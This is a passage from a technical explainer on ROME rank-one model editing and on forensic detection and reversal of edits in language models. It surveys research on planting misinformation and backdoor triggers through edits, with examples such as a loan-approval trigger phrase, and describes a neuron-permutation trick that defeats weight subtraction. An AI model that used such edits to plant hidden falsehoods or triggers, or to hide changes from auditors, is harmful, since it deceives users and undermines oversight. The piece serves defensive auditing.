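# Working out what a rank-one edit changed in a language model

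## What a model edit is and what an investigator has to find out

A model edit is a small, deliberate change to a trained language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. The editor wants to change the model's answer to one question without retraining the model or changing its other answers. One much-studied method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME rewrites a fact by adding a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, to the weights of a single layer.

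In the usual example, shown on the project's web page, Meng and colleagues edit GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, using the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome. Besides repeating the statement, the edited model completes a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin as though the tower stood in Rome. Given a prompt about nearby sights, it names places in Rome before the city's name has appeared in the text.

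Suppose an investigator receives this model with no record of its history and has to find out what the editor changed. "One matrix in one layer" is exact, but it doesn't identify the fact that was edited. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" identifies the fact but overstates the change. Tests in *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest that the edit works only when the words "Eiffel Tower" are in the prompt. Without those words, the model still answers a prompt about Rome with the Colosseum, and it still places the tower in Paris for some prompts about Paris. A similar edit changed a French actress's mother tongue to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films. Meng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that the edit works only from subject to answer and the reverse direction needs a second edit. So an investigator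 who has worked out the sentence the editor typed in still has to find the edit's reach, meaning all the prompts whose answers it changes, intended or not.

### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it, so every token $i$ has a running hidden state $h_i$, and at layer $l$ this is

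$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

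$$m = W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $x$ is the incoming hidden state after rescaling. The first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, stretches the vector, typically to four times its length according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The second matrix, $W$, brings it back to the original length. ROME alters $W$ and nothing else.

We can expect a change to $W$ to change a fact if we read the MLP as a key-value memory, a store that returns a value when it receives the matching key. This reading goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which pointed out that the two have almost the same form. The paper reads the MLP neuron by neuron, so that each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text and the corresponding column of the second matrix holds what to add when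 the pattern occurs. Meng and colleagues instead treat the layer as a whole. The key is the entire vector $k$ that enters $W$, and the value is the vector $v = Wk$ that comes out. The key that matters for an edit is the one at the subject's last token, which for the Eiffel Tower is "Tower". That key represents the subject, the value carries what the layer contributes about the subject, and attention in later layers passes this on to the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear.

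An experiment that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing supports this picture. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name. They then restored single hidden states from a run without noise to see which ones recovered the right answer. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. The recovery peaked at 6.6 points when they restored only the MLP's contribution at that token, and at 1.6 points when they restored only attention's.

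The result is less consistent for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in the same model to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few prompts, but they are reason to be wary of guessing the edited layer from where a fact seems to be stored. This uncertainty matters less to an investigator than to a theorist, because ROME writes the new fact into $W$ whether or not the model originally kept the old one there.

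### Fact triples, rank and the singular value decomposition

Editing research writes a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object: (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps $s$ and $r$ and replaces $o$ with a new object $o'$, here Rome. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for such edits, contains 21,919 records of this kind, each with a false new object. The original model is the model before the edit, the edited model is the one after it, and the weights of the altered matrix obey

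$$W' = W + \Delta W.$$

The update $\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix: the product of one column vector and one row vector. A toy case is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the key $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$. The key $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 2)$, and the key $(1, -1)$ gives $(0, 0)$. The output always lies along the same direction, and only its size depends on the key. So the row of a rank-one update determines which inputs it affects and how strongly, and the column determines what it adds to their outputs. In ROME, the row comes from the subject's key and the column from the change in value, so an investigator may be able to work out the edit from the update.

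The rank of a matrix in general is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a sum for any matrix $M$ and sorts it by size:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $u_i$ is a column of length one, at right angles to the other columns, and the rows $v_i^{\top}$ have the same property. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Suppose the toy update above went into the original matrix with entries $10, -10, -10, 10$. The SVD of the result is

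$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -8 \\ -8 & 12 \end{pmatrix} = 20 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An investigator who has both $W$ and $W'$ can find the update by subtracting $W$ from $W'$. With only $W'$, the investigator gets two pieces, of size 20 and size 4, and can't tell from the numbers that the smaller one is the edit. Real edits are harder to isolate. The toy update is exactly orthogonal to the original matrix, so it remains a separate piece, but a real weight matrix has a thousand or more pieces, and an edit generally mixes with several of them.

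### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The investigator's work divides into:

- detecting that someone edited the model at all
- locating the altered matrix
- identifying the changed behaviour, which means the subject, the relation and the new answer, and beyond those the reach
- reversing the edit, so that the model gives its original answer again

Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others, and an investigator need not identify an edit before reversing it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats restoring $o$ without knowing any part of the edited fact as a separate problem from recovering $o'$. It addresses the recovery of $o'$ first because $o'$ is the output an attacker would want.

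Reversal also requires the model to return to its original answer. A model that switches from "Rome" to "Madrid" has lost the edit without recovering the original fact. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) relates the task to machine unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a model with little damage elsewhere. Unlearning, however, does not require the model to return to a particular earlier answer.

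"Detection" causes the most confusion, because much of the literature uses the word for a narrower question. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) lists countermeasures that include classifiers that use a model's internal states while it answers to judge whether an edit produced the answer. Such a classifier needs facts to check, and, as Youssef and colleagues point out in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, an investigator rarely has a list of the facts that someone may have edited. The classifier can still be useful once an investigator suspects an edit, but it cannot rule out edits to facts that nobody tested.

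### What the investigator has access to

How much of each task an investigator can complete depends mostly on what they have access to. The table lists what is possible in principle for a single rank-one edit.

| Access | Detect | Locate | Identify | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and edited weights | Yes, by subtraction | Yes, only one matrix differs | Subject and relation by testing candidates, then the new answer from the edited model | Yes, by putting $W$ back |
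| Edited weights only | Possible, from unusual structure in the weights | Possible, by comparing layers | The new answer is the most direct target; the relation and subject need further work | Approximately, by removing the pieces that seem to carry the edit |
| Outputs only | Only if a test prompt falls within the edit's reach | No | Only for facts that the investigator thinks to ask about | No; a prompt can at most override the edit |

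An investigator who has both the original and edited weights can easily reverse the edit by restoring the original file. The only real work left is identifying what the edit changed. This is still worth doing because restoring the file doesn't reveal what the editor intended or which users got wrong answers in the meantime.

In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe what it takes to identify an edit, from the perspective of an attacker who wants to learn what it concealed. Their "white-box" attacker has the weights from before and after the edit, and knows the editing method and its settings. The attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the true subject and the true prompt, and the key covariance, a matrix of averages over many ordinary keys that ROME uses to compute its update. Sun and colleagues report that the covariance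 requirement can be relaxed. The candidate list is the assumption to worry about, because a method that ranks candidates will put one at the top even if the true subject isn't on the list.

Investigators could often download the original weights, because many edited models would be based on a public release. But if the publisher also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), the difference between the original and edited weights is no longer a single rank-one matrix.

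"Outputs only" can describe quite different levels of access. The "gray-box" attacker of Sun and colleagues sees the logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities, from both the original and the edited model, and can compare them prompt by prompt. An ordinary user of a hosted model sees only text from one version, so they can't make that comparison.

### Who needs to know

*Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating edits as a security problem. ROME needs only one example, changes at most one per cent of a model's weights and leaves the model's speed unchanged. Anyone can download a model from a site such as Hugging Face, change it and upload it again with a claim that it performs better, and nobody checks that the claimed training accounts for the whole change. The paper gives the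 example of a model that summarises news better, as claimed, but also contains a few planted falsehoods.

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert misinformation such as "Vaccines contain microchips" into Llama3-8b. After the edits, the model gave the false answer to 90 per cent of direct questions on common-sense topics, up from 1 per cent. For obscure technical claims, the figure after editing was 52 per cent. In Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b, however, ROME did slightly better on the obscure claims. They also found that injecting one stereotype about women could make a model's answers more biased on other questions about gender and even on questions about race.

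In newer tests reported in *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ROME edits succeeded 99 per cent of the time on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 87 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mao and colleagues conclude that such attacks are hard to detect because general abilities survive. But ROME's locality scores, which measure how well answers outside the edit hold up, were between 41 and 50 per cent on the three models. This doesn't fit their conclusion well, because an edit that changes other answers leaves traces that an investigator can find by asking the right questions.

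Another worry is that an edit can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. For example, a bank's model might approve any loan application that contains a certain phrase. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues describe BadEdit, an editing method that takes two minutes and as few as 15 poisoned samples to plant a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning.

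All these results come from researchers attacking their own copies of models, so they show what an editor could do but not how often anyone does it. Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that most people use commercial chatbots, whose weights outsiders cannot change. They partly answer it by arguing that journalists and privacy-minded organisations often prefer models they can run themselves, and that employees can access the commercial weights.

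Some edits damage a model enough to reveal that it was edited, but an investigator cannot count on this. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This failure is known to occur when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, and corrected versions of ROME avoid it.

Edits made in good faith also need checking. A developer may announce that an edit has corrected a model's outdated answer, but *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that edited models that pass the standard tests can still return to the old answer under carefully built prompts. An auditor would want to know whether the correction worked and whether the edit changed anything else. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues propose that hosting sites award badges to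 publishers who declare their edits. These declarations would be more useful if someone could check them against the weights.

Developers can also use edits to stop a model from revealing personal data, such as somebody's phone number. Sun and colleagues point out that comparing the model before and after the edit can then identify the person whose data the developer meant to hide. A developer whose original weights are already public therefore has good reason to try the investigation on the edited model before releasing it.

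## How ROME computes and writes its change

To edit a fact with ROME, a user supplies a subject, a prompt and a new answer. ROME computes a key that represents the subject, searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, and solves for the change to $W$ that maps the key to the value. Meng and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card. The layer to edit is a setting that stays the same for every fact, and for GPT-2 XL it is layer 18 of 48. The reasons for choosing a middle layer are weaker than they looked in 2022, but the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on them.

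### The key and the value

The key $k_*$, taken at the subject's last token, shifts a little with whatever text comes before the subject, so ROME averages it over a set of short random texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, which the model itself generates:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and $k(x)$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the text $x$.

The number of these prefixes is 50 in the main text of the ROME paper and 20 in its appendix, but the exact number doesn't seem to matter. Meng and colleagues scored edits on CounterFact with the harmonic mean of three success rates: on the edited prompt, on rewordings of it, and on similar subjects whose answers should not change. ROME scored 89.2 with either 20 or 60 prefixes and 86.1 with none.

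Every text in the average ends with the subject, so the key doesn't depend on the relation. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's city and an edit to its architect would use the same $k_*$ and could differ only in the value.

ROME looks for the value by gradient descent, the same kind of repeated small correction that trains a model, except that it adjusts a single vector and leaves the weights alone. The program runs the model on the editing prompt $p$, overwrites the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, and computes a loss:

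$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[\,o' \mid x_j + p\,] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big).$$

$P_z$ stands for the next-token probabilities with $z$ in place, and $P$ for those of the original model. The first term shrinks as the new answer becomes more probable. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P_z$ differs from $P$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. ROME computes this divergence on a prompt $p'$ of the form "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as a tower after the edit places it in Rome. This doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The best $z$ the search finds becomes $v_*$.

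The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, when the new answer has a probability of about 95 per cent or more, averaged over the prefixes. The model rarely assigns such a high probability to a fact it learned in training. On the 1,000 known facts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27 per cent.

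### Solving for the update

The edited matrix has to return $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. Infinitely many matrices do this, and ROME takes the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least. Stack a large number of ordinary keys as the columns of a matrix $K$, and let $V = WK$ hold the values that the original matrix returns for them. The problem is then

$$\min_{W'} \;\|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*,$$

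where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The standard way to handle the condition is a Lagrange multiplier, in this case a vector $\Lambda$ with as many entries as the output. The solution lies where the derivative of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(W'k_* - v_*)$$

with respect to $W'$ is zero, which gives

$$W'KK^{\top} - VK^{\top} = \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Because $V = WK$, the left side equals $(W' - W)KK^{\top}$, or $\Delta W\,C$ if we write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$. This $C$ is the key covariance. It is symmetric, so if it has an inverse,

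$$\Delta W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ turns the right side into $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$, and the left side has to equal the value change $r_* = v_* - Wk_*$. So $\Lambda$ is $r_*$ divided by the number in brackets, and

$$\boxed{\;\Delta W = \frac{r_*\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\;}$$

Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different premise, that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to the keys and values it stores. Nobody can check this for a real model, because the stored keys and values are unknown. But the result doesn't need this premise, because it is enough to require that the outputs for ordinary keys stay close to what they were.

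In this formula and all later ones, keys and values are columns, and $W$ multiplies a key from the left. The update's column is then proportional to $r_*$ and its row to $C^{-1}k_*$. Some papers and programs store the transposed matrix, which swaps the row and the column. Symbols also vary, and Youssef and colleagues, for example, write $W_N$ for the update.

The column $r_*$ carries the relation and the new answer. The row is $C^{-1}k_*$ rather than $k_*$ because many subjects have keys that partly overlap with $k_*$, and $C^{-1}$ reduces the overlap. $C$ is large in directions where ordinary keys tend to be large, so its inverse shrinks those directions in the row and leaves more weight on what is unusual about this subject. To estimate $C$, Meng and colleagues ran the model over random Wikipedia articles and collected 100,000 keys from all tokens, not just subject names.

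The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that it maps $k_*$ to exactly $r_*$. Because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, multiplying $C$ by a nonzero constant doesn't change the update. An investigator who re-estimates $C$ from public text therefore doesn't need to match its overall scale.

### A worked example

Take a layer whose keys have three entries and whose values have two, with

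$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original matrix returns $Wk_* = (2, 1)$, so the value change is $r_* = (2,5) - (2,1) = (0, 4)$. Dividing each entry of the key by the matching entry of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1, 0)$, and the denominator is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. The update is

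$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

As a check, $\Delta W k_* = (0,\; 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = (0, 4)$, and $W'k_* = (2, 5)$, which is $v_*$.

The key's largest entry is its first, but the update puts its largest weight on the second column because of $C$. Ordinary keys in this example have large first entries, so a weight in the first column would change the outputs for many of them.

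Some accounts leave $C$ out. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print ROME's formula with $k_*^{\top}$ in place of $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ and $k_*^{\top}k_*$ as the denominator. In the example, that would make the second row $(1.6, 0.8, 0)$. This update also sends $k_*$ to the right value, and it is smaller, with squared entries that sum to 3.2 instead of 5. But it changes the outputs for ordinary keys more, with a total squared change of 10.88 instead of ROME's 8. The difference also matters to an investigator, who must multiply the row of a real ROME update by $C$ to get the direction of the subject's key. Here that turns $(1, 2, 0)$ into $(4, 2, 0)$, which is twice $k_*$.

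### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Meng and colleagues chose a middle layer because of causal tracing, the experiment that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores single hidden states. The noise has three times the spread of the token vectors themselves. The score of a hidden state $h$, called its indirect effect, is the probability that the right answer $o$ regains when $h$ gets back its clean value in the noisy, or corrupted, run:

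$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } h}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o].$$

Large effects appeared not only at the subject's last token but also at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. To find out what the MLPs contributed to the earlier peak, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at the subject's last token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in higher layers kept its effect. Freezing attention made no such difference. These results pointed to the middle-layer MLPs as the place to edit.

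Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so the published figures for MLPs come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. This evidence therefore doesn't identify one layer. The subject's last token also wasn't always decisive. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the answer depended on "Mitsubishi".

ROME's success looked like confirmation. When Meng and colleagues tried it at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over best to rewordings at around layer 18. On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100 per cent of the edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of the rewordings. For similar subjects, the model still preferred the correct answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also reached 100 per cent on the edited prompts,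 but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move protected those subjects better, but reached only 48.7 per cent on rewordings. Fifteen volunteers found the text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact than text generated after this limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

These were strong results for 2022. They show that an edit can write a fact into a middle MLP, but not that the model had stored the old fact there. The comparison between tracing and editing used averages over many facts, which can hide the absence of any link between the two for individual facts.

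Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, individually traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each with ROME at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and a fact should be edited where it is stored, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

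ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent everywhere except the last layer, so the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mostly the failure of edits at the last layer, and there may have been little other variance to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored edits on rewordings and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset. They also changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer onto a subject with noise added, which is nearly the tracing experiment turned into an edit. Tracing never explained more than about 3 per cent of additional variance.

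The high success rates are more informative, because ROME could change facts at layer 6 even though tracing placed many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer overrides what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLPs. The experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models may behave differently. Tracing's finding about the subject's last token still holds up as a guide to where in the prompt to edit.

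An edit's location is therefore not evidence of where the model stored the original fact. An update in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL most likely means that the editor kept the default setting. If the edit works by overriding the original fact, the original answer may also remain in layers the editor didn't change.

### r-ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The first public ROME program did not compute quite the formula derived above. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered that it mixes two keys, the average $k_*$ and the key $k_o$ that comes from the editing prompt without any prefix:

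$$\Delta W_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_o}.$$

For most subjects the two keys are similar and the mistake does little harm. It matters when the subject is the first token of the prompt. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found the same inconsistency independently and showed, in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, that first tokens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have keys unlike those of any later token. The denominator can then come close to zero. In GPT-2 XL it averaged 0.04 for the edits that wrecked the model and 9.60 for normal ones. Suppose $k_o$ in the worked example were $(2, -0.9, 0)$. The denominator would drop from 2 to 0.1, and the second row of the update would be $(29.5, 59, 0)$ instead of $(1, 2, 0)$. The edited matrix would still return $v_*$ for $k_o$, but for $k_*$ it would return $(2, 119)$.

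Gupta and colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses $k_*$ throughout, so it computes the boxed formula. (They also tested p-ROME, which uses $k_o$ throughout.) For separate edits, the correction raised the combined CounterFact score from 89.3 to 92.2 on GPT-J and hardly changed it on GPT-2 XL. After 5,000 edits to the same copy of GPT-J, the score was 57.5 with the original program and 80.2 with r-ROME. When the subject comes at the start of a prompt, the corrected program leaves the model working, but the edit mostly fails. Yang and colleagues, who tested the same correction under the name C-ROME, found that it succeeded in only 5 per cent of these cases in GPT-2 XL. Success rose to 100 per cent when they put random text in front of the test prompt. The row of the update points along $C^{-1}k_*$ in both the original program and r-ROME, so an investigator can treat them alike in that respect,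 and only the column and the size differ.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, writes many facts at once. With the subjects' keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the value changes as the columns of $R$, its update to one layer is

$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The rank of this matrix is at most the number of facts. MEMIT gives up ROME's exact condition. It adds the error on the new facts to the error on ordinary keys and minimises the sum, so the new facts have to compete with the old ones. For a single fact the formula becomes

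$$\Delta W = \frac{r_*\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{1 + k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

which is ROME's update with an extra 1 below the line. In the worked example the denominator is 3 instead of 2, and the output moves by 2.67 instead of 4. The scale of $C$ now makes a difference, and the editor sets it with a weight, typically 15,000 times the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary keys.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce for each subject, then updates the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the input to the next. Even a single edited fact therefore makes a rank-one update to each of six matrices. MEMIT scales far better than ROME.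 After 10,000 MEMIT edits with facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7 per cent of the edited questions, compared with 21.0 per cent after the same number of ROME edits made one by one.

With AlphaEdit, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to protect existing knowledge more strictly, by projecting the update away from it. They compute the covariance of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and keep only the directions that those keys hardly use, meaning those with an eigenvalue below 0.01. The matrix $P$ projects any vector onto these directions, so $P$ turns the key of a preserved fact into almost nothing. For a first batch of edits the update is

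$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^{\top}P\,(K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1},$$

and later batches add a term inside the brackets that protects the earlier ones. For a single fact the row is proportional to $Pk_*$ instead of $C^{-1}k_*$, so recovering the subject takes a different calculation. The worked example shows what the method depends on. Ordinary keys there use all three directions, so $P$ is zero and AlphaEdit could not change anything. Real layers have thousands of directions, and many of them are nearly idle.

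After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit had succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts, MEMIT on 65.7 per cent and ROME on 64.4 per cent. Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the model's output for preserved knowledge unchanged, but their measurements show that this guarantee may cover little. Over the same 2,000 edits, the share of correct preferences for similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. The proof applies to the keys in the Wikipedia sample and treats small eigenvalues as zero, and the test subjects' keys are probably only partly protected. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced both the high success rate and the drop. When they kept editing, performance held up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

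## How to detect an edit and find the altered layer, and why that does not say what changed

An investigator who has the original weights can detect a ROME edit by subtracting each original matrix from its edited counterpart. The result is zero for every matrix except the one that ROME altered, and that matrix's name includes its layer number. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) call this kind of detection "trivial" in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*. The investigator should first check that both versions of the model have the same list of matrices, because some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and put their edits in an added module.

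The singular values of the difference then give its rank. One ROME edit leaves a single nonzero singular value. A MEMIT edit changes several matrices, and the rank of each difference generally equals the number of edited facts, which is how Sun and colleagues count the edits in their attack. Strictly, the rank gives only the minimum number of edited facts. If an editor uses ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome and then to change its architect, both edits use the tower's key, so the two updates have nearly the same row and their sum is very close to rank one. A rank-one difference therefore suggests a single subject, but the editor may have changed more than one fact about it.

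### Rounding, quantisation and fine-tuning

Stored weights have limited precision, so the remaining singular values are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the true update is the toy matrix with four entries of 2, and rounding turns the observed difference into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1.9 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix with singular values of 4.00 and 0.10 instead of 4 and 0 technically has rank two, but the gap between the values suggests one real component plus some noise. An investigator should therefore look for such a gap rather than count the nonzero values.

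Many public models come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the available numbers near 0.02 lie about 0.00012 apart. If an edit moves a weight of that size by less than half the gap, rounding restores the original weight, and subtraction gives zero for that entry. The larger entries of the update survive, so the investigator sees a patchy copy of a rank-one matrix. (Rounding that erased the whole update would also erase the edit.)

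Quantisation stores each weight in only 8 or even 4 bits to save memory. If the publisher quantised the model after editing it, every quantised matrix differs from the original, so a nonzero difference no longer identifies the edited one. The rank-one update can still stand out in the singular values of the difference. If the quantisation errors behave like independent random noise of typical size $s$, the largest singular value of an $m \times n$ matrix of them is close to $s(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})$. For the edited matrix in GPT-J, with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, that is $192s$. A rank-one update whose entries have typical size $a$ has a singular value of $a\sqrt{mn}$, or $8{,}192a$, which exceeds the noise's largest singular value when $a$ is more than about $s/43$. Real quantisation errors aren't fully independent, so this is a rough guide, but it explains why an edit too small to see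 in the individual weights can be obvious in the singular values. With simple rounding schemes, it is easier to quantise the original model with the same program and settings, so that the unaltered matrices match again.

Fine-tuning is a harder case because its changes are not random noise. If the publisher trained the model further, the difference in each layer includes the effect of that training, and the difference in one layer also includes the edit. Training can produce large singular values too, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, adds a low-rank matrix to each layer it touches, so a low-rank difference doesn't prove that anyone edited a fact. An investigator can at best compare neighbouring layers and look for one whose difference contains a large piece that the others lack. This should work when the edit is strong and the fine-tuning light, but it isn't guaranteed.

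An editor can also make subtraction fail on purpose. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so swapping two rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the matching columns of $W$ changes both matrices but not the model's answers. The swap is easy to undo after a ROME edit because ROME doesn't change the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$. The investigator can match each row to its identical copy in the original and put the columns of $W'$ back in order.

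### Columns that point the same way

Without the original weights, the investigator has to find structure in $W'$ that ordinary training would not produce. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, an early version of *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, measured how similar the columns of $W'$, one for each neuron, are to one another. (They store the matrix the other way round and speak of rows.) For columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the average pairwise cosine similarity is

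$$\mathrm{pcs}(W') = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(w_i, w_j).$$

The cosine is 1 for two columns that point the same way, 0 for columns at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. GPT-J's matrix has 134 million pairs of columns, but their cosines can be summed without computing each one. If $\hat{w}_j$ is column $j$ scaled to length one and $n$ is the number of columns, the sum over all pairs, counting each pair twice, equals $\|\sum_j \hat{w}_j\|^2 - n$, which takes one pass over the matrix.

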